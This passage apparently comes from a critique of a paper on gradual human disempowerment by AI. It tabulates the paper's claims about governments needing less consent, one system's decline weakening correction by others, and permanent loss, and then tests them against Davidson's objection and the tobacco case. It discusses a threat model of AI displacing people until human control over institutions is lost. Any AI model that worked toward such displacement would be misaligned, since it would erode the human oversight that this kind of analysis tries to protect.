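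| Governments raise less from work, so they need less consent | A cause and a condition | Taxes on work shrink, but strikes and tax revolts still force concessions | The condition is absent in the United States; oil states meet part of it | Yes: nobody has said how far revenue from work must fall |
| Governments that need less consent respond less | A direction, with several possible causes | Policy follows public opinion as closely as before | Oil seems to help autocrats, but democracies mostly survive it | Yes: the size of the effect decides how much to worry |
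| Decline in one system weakens correction by the others | A direction and some examples | A correction in one system lasts without weakening another | Governments have curbed harmful industries before, but people still did the work | Yes: without a stated cost, any correction can look like a shifted burden |
| The loss becomes permanent | An outcome | Little, before it happens | Nothing yet | Yes, for anyone deciding whether to wait |

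The claim that decline spreads from one system to another needs the most work. Kulveit and colleagues say that the connections between systems can carry improvement as well as harm. Davidson asked why, in that case, systems that start out serving people wouldn't correct each other. The paper's answer is that the same incentive to replace people operates in all of them at once. That is a reason to expect corrections to fail together, but it doesn't show how strong a correction would have to be to succeed.

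The paper uses the tobacco industry as an example of companies corrupting both politics and culture, which they did for decades. Then governments taxed and restricted cigarettes, attitudes changed, and smoking in rich countries fell by more than half. A defender of the paper can say that this correction worked because voters, doctors and officials still had power of their own. To turn that explanation into a prediction about AI, she would have to choose an industry in which AI has replaced most of the people and say beforehand which regulations will fail there and how soon.
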